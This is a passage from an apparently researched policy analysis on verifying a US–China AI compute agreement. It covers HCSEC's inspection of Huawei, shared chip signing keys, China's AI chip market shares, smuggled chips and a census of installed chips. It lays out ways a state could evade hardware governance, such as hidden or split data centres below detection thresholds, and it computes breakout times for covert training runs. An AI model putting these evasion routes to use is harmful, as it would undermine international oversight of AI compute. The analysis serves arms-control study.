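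Britain has tried this with a Chinese supplier. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the Huawei equipment in British telephone and internet networks. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, Huawei owned the center, but its staff, 38 people at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Outside auditors checked every year that the center could act independently of Huawei's headquarters. British security officials and Huawei both approved the building, which could hold all of Huawei's source code.

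Even with this access, the center struggled for years to match source code to the software in use. Its first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Huawei finished supplying the rest in 2017, and the HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that the new packages all contained more code than the old ones. Huawei and the center then worked on four products and produced a repeatable build for one. British networks could not use that version because it depended on other software versions that they did not have.

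The main obstacle was Huawei's disorganized build process. The center found leftover files from earlier projects, several copies of the same component, and old tools that could produce a different binary each time. The HCSEC Oversight Board's annual report for 2020 says the center had matched eight product builds, but each match was still a special project for Britain rather than a result of Huawei's normal process. Huawei promised matching builds for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's annual report for 2021.

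The HCSEC Oversight Board stressed in 2019 that matching a binary to its source code gives no assurance that the code is secure. The center completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, some of them serious. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But a planted flaw can look just like a mistake, and an attacker who knows about a flaw can use it whether or not it was planted. For three years in a row, the board said it could offer only "limited assurance" about the equipment already in British networks.

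This was still very useful to Britain. The NCSC understood the defects well enough to direct repairs, and it saw finding so many problems as a sign that the system was working. A jointly governed chip might be easier to inspect than Huawei's products, because its security firmware could be much smaller and both governments could insist on reproducible builds from the start. However, Huawei wanted to keep selling to British companies, which gave Britain leverage that Washington and Beijing might not have over each other's chipmakers.

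Inspectors could also use what they learn for attacks. The center normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected network companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was important enough to national security, Britain could delay telling Huawei the details while it protected its own networks, and it did so in 2019. American or Chinese inspectors who found a flaw in the other country's firmware might be tempted to keep it for their own intelligence agencies. The two states would probably want a rule on how soon inspectors must disclose flaws, but neither could be sure that the other was obeying it.

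The center's job became harder in 2019, when the United States restricted sales to Huawei. The company began replacing American components, and the center found it would need to do much more hardware analysis to provide the same confidence. After the United States tightened the restrictions in 2020, the NCSC advised British network companies to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared it could no longer provide enough assurance about them. Export controls could similarly disrupt a joint inspection system for AI chips, since a new supplier for one component could mean a new round of inspections.

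### What each side could rely on, and for how long

A state could be fairly confident that no factory had made a visible alteration to thousands of its chips if it had the layout files, a random sample of the chips and a design that avoids look-alike cells. It would be less confident about the newest chips, at least until somebody repeats the experiments on them. With the source code and reproducible builds, it could also be confident that its chips were running the firmware it had reviewed. It would be much less confident that the chip's designer had not hidden a subtle weakness in the design or the code.

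A state that relies on its rival's chips for accurate reports would need the same checks, but it would have less access. Arms inspectors face a similar problem, which they call authentication, when they must trust measurements from equipment the other side has handled. The inspected state could refuse to hand over chips from a military data center, or withhold the layout files by calling them trade secrets. Its reasons might be genuine, so a refusal would not prove cheating.

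These limits strengthen the case for putting the governance functions in a small, separate device, especially if it could be made with an older manufacturing process. A flexHEG's guarantee processor might be made this way, if the resulting chip were fast enough to handle the data passing through it. Petrie's scattered security blocks would be harder to inspect because they are part of the AI chip itself. A separate device would not protect against a kill switch in the AI chip, so a Chinese data center using American processors would still face that risk.

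Looking for a hidden kill switch may also be easier in a device that has no official one. In a verification-only device, any circuit or code that could stop the AI chip would need an explanation. An enforcement device already contains a function that stops the chip, so inspectors would have to show that nobody except the authorized signers could trigger it.

A circuit does not change after manufacture, so inspectors could examine a design once and then sample each new batch of chips. A firmware update, however, can replace all the code they reviewed. A state that spent a year approving version 12 would know very little about version 13 if the chipmaker had rewritten large parts of it. The British center had this problem repeatedly, because Huawei's updates often changed a large share of the code. In 2019 the center also had to analyze five versions of the same Huawei mobile base station for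 Britain's four network operators.

A security update can introduce new weaknesses. After the center found critical flaws in some of Huawei's broadband equipment in 2019, Huawei fixed them but also added a command that could switch off other protections. The NCSC attributed this to poor engineering. The center caught the new problem because it checked the repair as well as the original product.

If both states had to sign each update, each government could compile the source code in its own laboratory, confirm that the result had the expected hash, and review the changes since the last version before signing. If one state could sign alone, the other would have to finish its review before installing the update, because rollback protection might prevent it from going back to the earlier version it had already checked.

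Regular reviews would take many skilled people. The NCSC wanted the British center to examine each relevant product at least once every two years. Firmware that expired every three months, as in Aarne and Petrie's example, would need a review eight times as often. The center already depended on automatic code-scanning software, and better tools, including AI, could shorten the work. The same tools could help a rival find flaws to exploit before anyone repaired them.

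Urgent updates would be the hardest to handle. If hackers were already using a flaw, a government could sign the repair after a quick look and risk accepting a backdoor, or take several weeks to review it and leave its data centers exposed. The two states could make this choice easier by requiring urgent updates to change as little code as possible and by letting each other's reviewers follow the work as programmers wrote it. They could also agree to review the update fully afterward and commit to replacing it if either side found a problem, though a backdoor could do its damage before that review was complete.

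## How many of China's AI chips shared keys would reach

A jointly held key works only on chips whose makers built it in, and Chinese companies probably now sell more AI chips in China than foreign companies do. Chip counts give a rough estimate of how much of China's new computing power the keys would not reach if only American companies took part, but they don't indicate whether Beijing would accept shared keys.

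### Who sells AI chips in China

The most recent figures are shipment counts from the market research firm IDC. According to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip company T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

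Nvidia was still the largest single seller, but those five Chinese companies together had 47% of the market, and IDC tracks six more. IDC's count is therefore compatible with *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026), which reported in July that Chinese companies together had more than half the market.

Huawei's own claim is harder to reconcile with IDC's figures. In September its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that Huawei's Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in China, at least in the data that can be counted, according to *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Huawei conceded in its press release that Nvidia's share is difficult to measure, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). A user's post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *华为：昇腾AI芯片中国份额已超过英伟达* (2026), put the shares at 50% for Huawei and 8%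 for Nvidia. The research firm Bernstein had already forecast the same figures for 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), so the post is probably not independent evidence.

Other forecasts also give foreign companies a small share. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported that the research firm TrendForce expected foreign companies to have 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, Chinese chip suppliers 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves the other 23%. By August, TrendForce was forecasting a Chinese share of 90%, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* in Tom's Hardware.

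Part of the gap comes from comparing a forecast with a count, but these firms also disagree about the past. For 2025, Bernstein put Nvidia's market share at about 40%, and TrendForce put the share of all foreign suppliers at 34%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reported that IDC gave Nvidia alone 55%. The firms must be counting different chips or measuring them differently.

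It is unclear which Nvidia chips IDC's figure of 678,000 includes. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that IDC does not say which products it counted, or whether they include Nvidia's powerful B200 and B300. The figure might include chips that arrived unofficially. Tom's Hardware says Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that the company's share there was zero.

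The share of China's AI chips that shared keys would reach also depends on whether chips are measured by units, revenue or computing power. A B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT each count as one unit. The research group Epoch AI puts the B300's price at roughly $40,000 and assumes $20,000 for the 950DT, so the B300 counts about twice as much by revenue. It counts almost seven times as much by peak arithmetic performance. Huawei may look strongest by revenue, since it expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Computing power is the right measure for shared keys, because an agreement would limit what the chips can do, not how many there are.

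### How much computing power China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips for the whole world, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but with less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei at 1% to 2% of American production.

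H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic performance, and Huawei's chips compare better on some other measures. Some analysts told ABC News that the Ascend 950 series was roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200, whereas Epoch AI puts its arithmetic performance at about half that of the older H100. The 950DT matches the H100 in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory, which often matters more for running a finished model than for training one. An agreement that restricted running models would have to count chips differently from one that restricted training.

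Huawei's small share of world output can also make the risk look smaller than it is. If a leading developer trains with about 100,000 H100s, Huawei's production this year equals almost nine such clusters on paper.

Two things limit how fast that production can grow. One is yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a large piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip measuring 137 square millimeters with a 70% yield. At the same density of defects, a piece with an area of A square millimeters would have a yield of:

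0.7^(A/137)

For a piece of 800 square millimeters, the yield is only 12%. Huawei seems to have designed around this problem. Its best chip of 2025 used two pieces of about 665 square millimeters each, and the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. In this example, that change would raise the yield of each piece from 18% to 35%, but it leaves less room for circuits. The 70% is an assumption, and Huawei's real yields may be quite different.

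The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed beside the processor. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that millions of Ascend processors would need at most 20,000. China has far less HBM to go with them. Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million Ascends shows how Huawei gets by:

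| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled, or obtained through smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The stockpile should run out this year. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make chips equal to about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Chips with slower memory would add to that. Production could then rise quickly as Chinese memory factories expand, and on optimistic assumptions Epoch AI estimates 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. An agreement that left out Chinese chips would therefore miss fairly little new computing power for the next two years, but possibly a great deal by the end of the decade.

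### Coverage with and without Chinese chips

Coverage is the share of a country's computing power that the keys govern:

coverage = computing power of governed chips / computing power of all chips

IDC's figures allow a rough estimate for the chips that China acquired in the first half of 2026, assuming the keys had already existed. Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34% of the market, so the total was about 2 million. Huawei's 572,000 chips were equivalent to 336,000 H100s, at the 0.59 H100-equivalents per chip implied by Epoch AI's estimate. For T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives unit counts and computing power that work out at 0.13 to 0.26 H100-equivalents per chip, so their 380,000 chips came to about 67,000. Another 380,000 chips came from companies that TechNode does not name. If those companies were all Chinese and their chips were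 like those of the smaller makers in ChinaTalk's list, they would add about 72,000, bringing the total for Chinese chips to 475,000 H100-equivalents.

The large unknown is what Nvidia sold. ChinaTalk rates the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia designed for China, at 0.15 H100-equivalents and the B200 at 2.5. The H200 counts as about 1.

| If Nvidia's chips were all | Coverage if only American chips carry the keys | Coverage if Huawei's chips carry them too |
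|---|---|---|
| H20s | 18% | 76% |
| H200s | 59% | 88% |
| B200s | 78% | 94% |

The real mix was probably between the extremes, so keys on American chips alone might have reached from a fifth to three-quarters of the new computing power. Even at the top of that range, they would miss a quarter of it. If every Chinese maker joined, the keys would cover everything except chips the makers failed to declare. Huawei accounts for most of the difference, and if it were the only Chinese maker to join, the keys would miss only 139,000 H100-equivalents.

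These numbers would fall if Nvidia's share fell. If American companies supplied only 10% of the units, in line with TrendForce's August forecast, and Chinese chips stayed as powerful as in this estimate, keys on American chips would cover between 4% and 44%.

The United States could raise coverage by selling China more chips that carry the keys. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that if the United States exported 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If all of those chips carried the keys and China made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of its own that year, coverage would be around 72%, but the 1.2 million would remain ungoverned. Even when coverage is high, the ungoverned chips can be enough for a breakout, so negotiators would need to watch the amount of ungoverned computing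 power as well as the ratio.

### Bringing Chinese chips in

Under reciprocal keys, Nvidia and Huawei would both build the two governments' public keys into their chips. Huawei plans a new Ascend generation every year until 2030, so it would have regular opportunities to add the keys in hardware. Beijing would appear to gain more from the exchange, since Nvidia makes about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei. That might persuade Beijing to join, but it also gives Washington a reason to refuse, at least if the keys could stop a chip from running. Each state would give up much less with verification-only keys. The internet companies that design their own chips would be harder to include than Huawei because they may never sell those chips, so outsiders would have no sales to count.

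In return, the United States could relax the export controls that keep foreign HBM out of China, but only for chips that carried the keys. Epoch AI's work on smuggling suggests that if Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output that year would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. The keys would cover more of China's chips, but China would also have far more computing power, and inspectors would have to check that none of the HBM ended up in chips without the keys.

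Jointly designed monitoring devices would not require changing the chips, but one design might not suit both countries' data centers. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack at full speed and uses a slower network between racks. A tap on the slower network could record traffic between these groups of 72. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting far more of them, and the system it plans to ship at the end of 2026 links up to 8,192. Together they have about as much computing power as 4,100 H100s, so a tap at the edge of the system would miss most of the traffic in a substantial training run. Inspectors would need taps inside the system, on links that each carry about a terabyte per second. Huawei describes the protocol for these links as open, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), and an open protocol might make the taps easier to design.

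Factory inspections could establish how many chips there are to govern. The best place to count may be the packaging plants, where every processor is joined to its memory, whatever kind it is. Memory plants are another obvious place, because HBM is scarce and only two Chinese companies, CXMT and XMC, are beginning to make it in quantity. The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects this year needs four stacks of HBM, so a million stacks could supply at most 250,000 of them. However, a count of HBM would miss the half of this year's Ascends that use slower memory. Counting wafers at SMIC would not establish the number of chips either, because its advanced lines can process three times as many wafers as Huawei is likely to need.

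Inspectors at those plants could also check random samples of chips for the keys. They would still have to know about every plant, and SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building its own chip factories. China would presumably want equal access to the factories that make Nvidia's chips. Those belong mainly to TSMC, a Taiwanese company, so the United States could not grant that access on its own.

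### Whether American chips matter more than their share

The best argument for starting with American chips alone is that Chinese developers still want them for the most demanding work. Li reports that Nvidia remains dominant in frontier training despite losing market share. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, so its chips probably deliver less of their theoretical performance. If so, coverage would be higher than in the table when measured by useful training capacity.

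Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that they can use about 1 million H100-equivalents this way, more than the 904,000 it counted across all Chinese-made chips. Keys built into every new American chip would eventually reach rented chips too. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, citing network delays, but a slow connection to China should not much affect a run entirely inside a data center in Malaysia.

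A preference for Nvidia is much weaker than dependence on it, though. Huawei already operates a data center in Inner Mongolia whose Ascend chips have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The company is testing a system of 256,000 chips, which it says Chinese laboratories will need to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters. At half an H100 each, those chips would have the computing power of nearly 130,000 H100s. Epoch AI has not seen enough results from real workloads to conclude that such systems make up for weaker chips, and Huawei has an interest in saying that they do.

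The keys would also weaken Chinese laboratories' preference for Nvidia chips. A laboratory that expected Washington to have any say over its Nvidia chips would have a new reason to put up with Huawei's software, and the more laboratories used that software, the faster Huawei could find and fix its faults. A government planning a breakout would accept a slow and wasteful training run if that was the only kind the keys could not stop. Keys on American chips alone might delay such a run over the next few years, but they would not reliably prevent it.

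## How much computing power is already installed without the keys

The AI chips already in data centers would lack the shared keys even if every new chip carried them. The two states would have to find those chips and bring them under some kind of control, or make sure that neither side could do much with the ones left over. Most of the installed chips are in the United States, so this is at least as much a problem for Beijing as for Washington.

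### The existing stock

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had the computing power of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the world's total. That puts the total at about 20 million. These figures are evidently in H100-equivalents, but inspectors would have to count physical chips.

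Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 13.5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents arrived that year. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that rate held through 2026, another 34 million would arrive this year, bringing the total to about 54 million. This is an extrapolation, but it fits the estimate that Nvidia will produce 23 million this year. Google's own chips added 2 million in the third quarter.

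China's share of installed computing power depends on whether one counts chips by owner or by location. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up, and reports that 72% of the computing power since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese AI systems as lower bounds because little information is public.

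Applying the shares by location to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents gives about 14.5 million in the United States and 2 million in China. If the keys went only into new chips, the United States would begin the agreement with about seven times as much ungoverned computing power as China.

The other 18% is in third countries, where Chinese companies increasingly rent computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a forecast that Chinese companies will have remote access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, up from 1 million this year. A census limited to the United States and China would miss all of these chips unless their host countries cooperated.

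### Smuggled chips

Chips that entered China in violation of American export controls are the hardest part of its stock to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would provide most of China's computing power.

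Epoch AI estimated the amount of computing power smuggled into China in two ways and combined the results. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, and got about 700,000.

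The weakest input is the share of smuggling that has been discovered, which Epoch AI estimates at 10% to 80%. Before any other adjustment, 300,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 if 80% had been discovered and 3 million if 10% had.

Even in the known cases, it is unclear how many chips reached China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed most of it on to China. In the indictment, the prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth arrived.

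Epoch AI's estimate is higher than earlier ones, such as ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, partly because it assumes that smugglers moved newer and more powerful chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

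Smuggled chips do not add to the world total, because somebody bought them legally first. Many are probably among the 3.36 million H100-equivalents held by smaller or unknown owners.

Beijing could probably find many of these chips. Selling them is legal inside China, and reporters have found dozens of dealers offering them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found public records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. But owners might hesitate to declare their chips to a registry that American prosecutors could read. An amnesty for chips declared by a deadline would help, though it would require Washington to forgive violations of its export controls.

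### How inspectors could find hidden data centers

Sales records are the best place to start counting installed chips. Epoch AI traced most of the world's computing power to its owners using only chipmakers' revenue reports, analysts' estimates and other public information, and governments could also demand the invoices. These records show who bought a chip but not necessarily where it is now, so inspectors would also need ways to find the buildings that house the chips.

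Outsiders can learn a lot about a large data center that nobody is trying very hard to hide, such as Huawei's at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) combines satellite images with Huawei's documents. The images show that the buildings replaced villages, and the documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models. In an image from August 18, 2026, colored blurs on some cooling-tower fans show that they were turning, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the building was in use.

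Data centers get much harder to detect below about 10 megawatts (MW), the power needed for roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that data centers can be recognized by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site can fit into 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on so small a building. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive equipment outside. The 10 MW figure comes from a test in which a classifier that Joshua Clymer built recognized every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

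Electricity records have the same weakness. An AI data center draws power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and refrigerated warehouses. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW. Inspectors would also need the utility's help, and a state could avoid creating utility records by generating its own power.

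How much computing power 10 MW can support depends on the chips. According to Epoch AI, Horinger gets about 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW, so 10 MW of similar Huawei chips would provide about 4,800. Newer chips provide more computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 while its electrical capacity tripled, which implies that each megawatt provided about a third more computing power every year. If satellites could spot only sites of 10 MW or more, the sites they missed could therefore hold more computing power each year.

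All of this assumes nobody is deliberately hiding the site. A government could put the chips underground or in an existing factory that already has large cooling equipment. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from buried machinery, but they would have to be nearby, and damping could defeat them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

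A state could also divide its reserve among several buildings and train one model across them. Ten sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each would hold 50,000 in total, and each site would be below the 10 MW level. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives this as one reason to track chips instead of searching for secret data centers. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

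### What to do with old chips

Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. Owners would register their chips, and inspectors would make random visits to check that the chips were still there and not part of an undeclared cluster. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to show whether any left the building. Aarne and Petrie would have owners register even fairly weak data center chips, since this costs little and would make it easier to tighten the rules later.

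Registering a chip does not let anyone control it with a key. In principle, Nvidia could sign a firmware update that made its existing chips recognize the two governments' keys, but an owner planning to cheat would not install it. The update also would not make the chips harder to tamper with, since nobody could add Petrie's scattered security blocks to a finished chip.

An external device is more promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Negotiators might begin with the newest and most powerful chips.

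A simpler option is to restrict the cables that connect the chips. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, because that requires sending only small amounts of text. Large training runs need chips to exchange far more data, so the groups could not work together efficiently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this feasible with minor changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors have physical access. The method would suit old chips well because it needs neither new keys nor access to the owner's code.

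The oldest chips may not be worth this trouble. ChinaTalk estimates that the 198,000 A100s China bought before the export controls have the computing power of only about 62,000 H100s. It rates a B200 as equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so about 25,000 B200s would provide as much. Owners could scrap the A100s under supervision, or switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

Old chips also make up a smaller share of computing power as new ones arrive. Suppose every chip made from the start of 2027 carried the keys and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Chips without keys would fall to about 40% of the world's computing power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three, even if none of them wore out. This is reassuring if each state mainly fears falling behind the other, but much less so if the two have agreed that nobody may train a model above a fixed limit, because the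 old chips' total computing power would not fall and they could still train one. An agreement that slowed chip production would also make the old chips' share fall more slowly.

### How quickly a hidden reserve could finish a training run

Breakout time is how long a state would need to do something useful with its ungoverned chips. The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose a state has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and its training run uses 40% of that capacity. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. For a run of C operations on N chips:

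days = C / (N × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400)

The last number is the number of seconds in a day. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above a limit, which is 10²⁴ operations in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
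| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 660,000 (median estimate of smuggled chips) | 1 hour | 11 hours | 4 days | 44 days |

These times could be too long or too short. An H100 runs about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, which would roughly halve the times. Hardware failures, slow connections between sites and immature software would lengthen them. A developer also usually needs many smaller experiments before a large run.

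A run of 10²⁶ operations is also no longer exceptional. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger has about 81,000, but it is only 7% as powerful as the current largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, which could finish the run in about two and a half days. A secret run of this size would matter mainly if the agreement had stopped everyone else from doing the same.

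The other side would have to notice the run, confirm it and respond before it finished. No real breakout has happened to show how long this would take, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response out of their analysis. The Supermicro case suggests it could be slow. According to Epoch AI, American officials put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the accusations became public. Governments can act on secret intelligence sooner than they can prove a case, but a state accused of breaking a treaty would demand proof.

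If the whole process took 30 days, a reserve of more than about 96,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations before it ended. If it took 90 days, about 32,000 would be enough, and if it took six months, about 16,000. The other side might get an earlier warning from preparations, such as chips disappearing from a registered data center, but not from a site that was already running secretly when the agreement began.

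### Whether a census could find enough

Aarne and Petrie think a census could achieve very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in large data centers and already keep records for export controls. Epoch AI's ownership figures support them, with five American companies holding 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Aarne and Petrie accept that a government could make companies falsify their records, and that nobody could conclusively prove that it had no secret data centers. But they expect the unaccounted computing power to be comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards.

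High coverage may still not be enough. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a 90-day response, each side could tolerate the other hiding about 32,000 H100-equivalents. Even if inspectors had found all of China's other chips, they would have to find 95% of its smuggled ones, using the median estimate of how many there are. Finding 99% of the 14.5 million H100-equivalents on the American side would leave 145,000, enough to finish a run of that size in 20 days. Those chips would probably be scattered among many owners, so they would be dangerous only if the government gathered them or linked them together, but Beijing would want some assurance that it had not. With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, each side could tolerate ten times as many hidden chips, and a census would be much more likely to succeed.

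Barnett is more pessimistic, partly because both states may have AI chips in military data centers that they will not let a rival inspect. Even a state that had honestly declared every civilian chip could not easily prove that its military sites held no large reserve. Barnett's other reason is that algorithmic progress would shrink the tolerable reserve. Even at Barnett's lowest rate, a threefold gain each year, it would fall from 32,000 to about 11,000 after one year and to 3,600 after two, which is far below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

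Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms help everyone. Developers with the most computing power would use the same advances to build better models, and could use those models to defend against whatever others built with less computing power. An agreement would then need to govern only the most powerful models at any given time.

This argument is persuasive if AI development on governed chips keeps advancing under agreed safety rules. It fails under a freeze, because development on those chips would have to stay below the limit while a hidden project used the new algorithms to overtake it. Shared keys would therefore last longer under an agreement that supervised AI progress than under one that stopped it.

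Barnett would also restrict research into better algorithms to protect a freeze. Relatively few people can make important advances, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But if AI systems could do the research, a secret project would need far fewer of those people, and watching researchers would reveal much less.

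## China's policy and conduct towards foreign-controlled technology

China would have to agree before inspectors could count the AI chips in the country or Huawei could build shared keys into new ones. The United States has never offered China an equal share in signing keys, so nobody knows how China would respond. But Chinese officials have spent more than ten years deciding how much foreign-controlled technology to allow into the country's banks, ministries and data centers, and they describe what they want as "secure and controllable" technology.

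### What "secure and controllable" has required

China turned the phrase into detailed demands on banks in 2014. iTnews' *China suspends invasive cyber security rules* describes the bank rules as part of a wave of Chinese policies that came about 18 months after Edward Snowden's disclosures. Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had revealed that American spies planted code in exported American technology.

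In September and December 2014, China's banking regulator and other departments issued rules on banks' information technology, which the law firm King & Wood Mallesons summarized. Each bank had to raise the "secure and controllable" share of its technology by at least 15% a year, to at least 75% by 2019. An appendix divided products into more than 60 types, each with its own conditions. Depending on the product, a supplier might have to open a research and service center in China, file its source code with the regulator, or use intellectual property that Chinese citizens or institutions owned or controlled. For many kinds of hardware, the source code requirement included firmware, according to Mondaq. According to China-US Focus (2015), the requirements also included approved encryption and surveillance "ports" built into the hardware.

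Only some of these demands would help against sabotage. Inspectors who have the source code can look for a backdoor. Chinese ownership of a patent doesn't make a machine safer, although a foreign government might find it harder to cut off supply. A surveillance port would itself be a way into the bank's computers.

The regulators suspended the rules in April 2015 and promised to amend and reissue them. iTnews reports that the broader policy favored products developed in China or products whose makers had shown their source code to Chinese inspectors, which still left foreign suppliers two ways to qualify.

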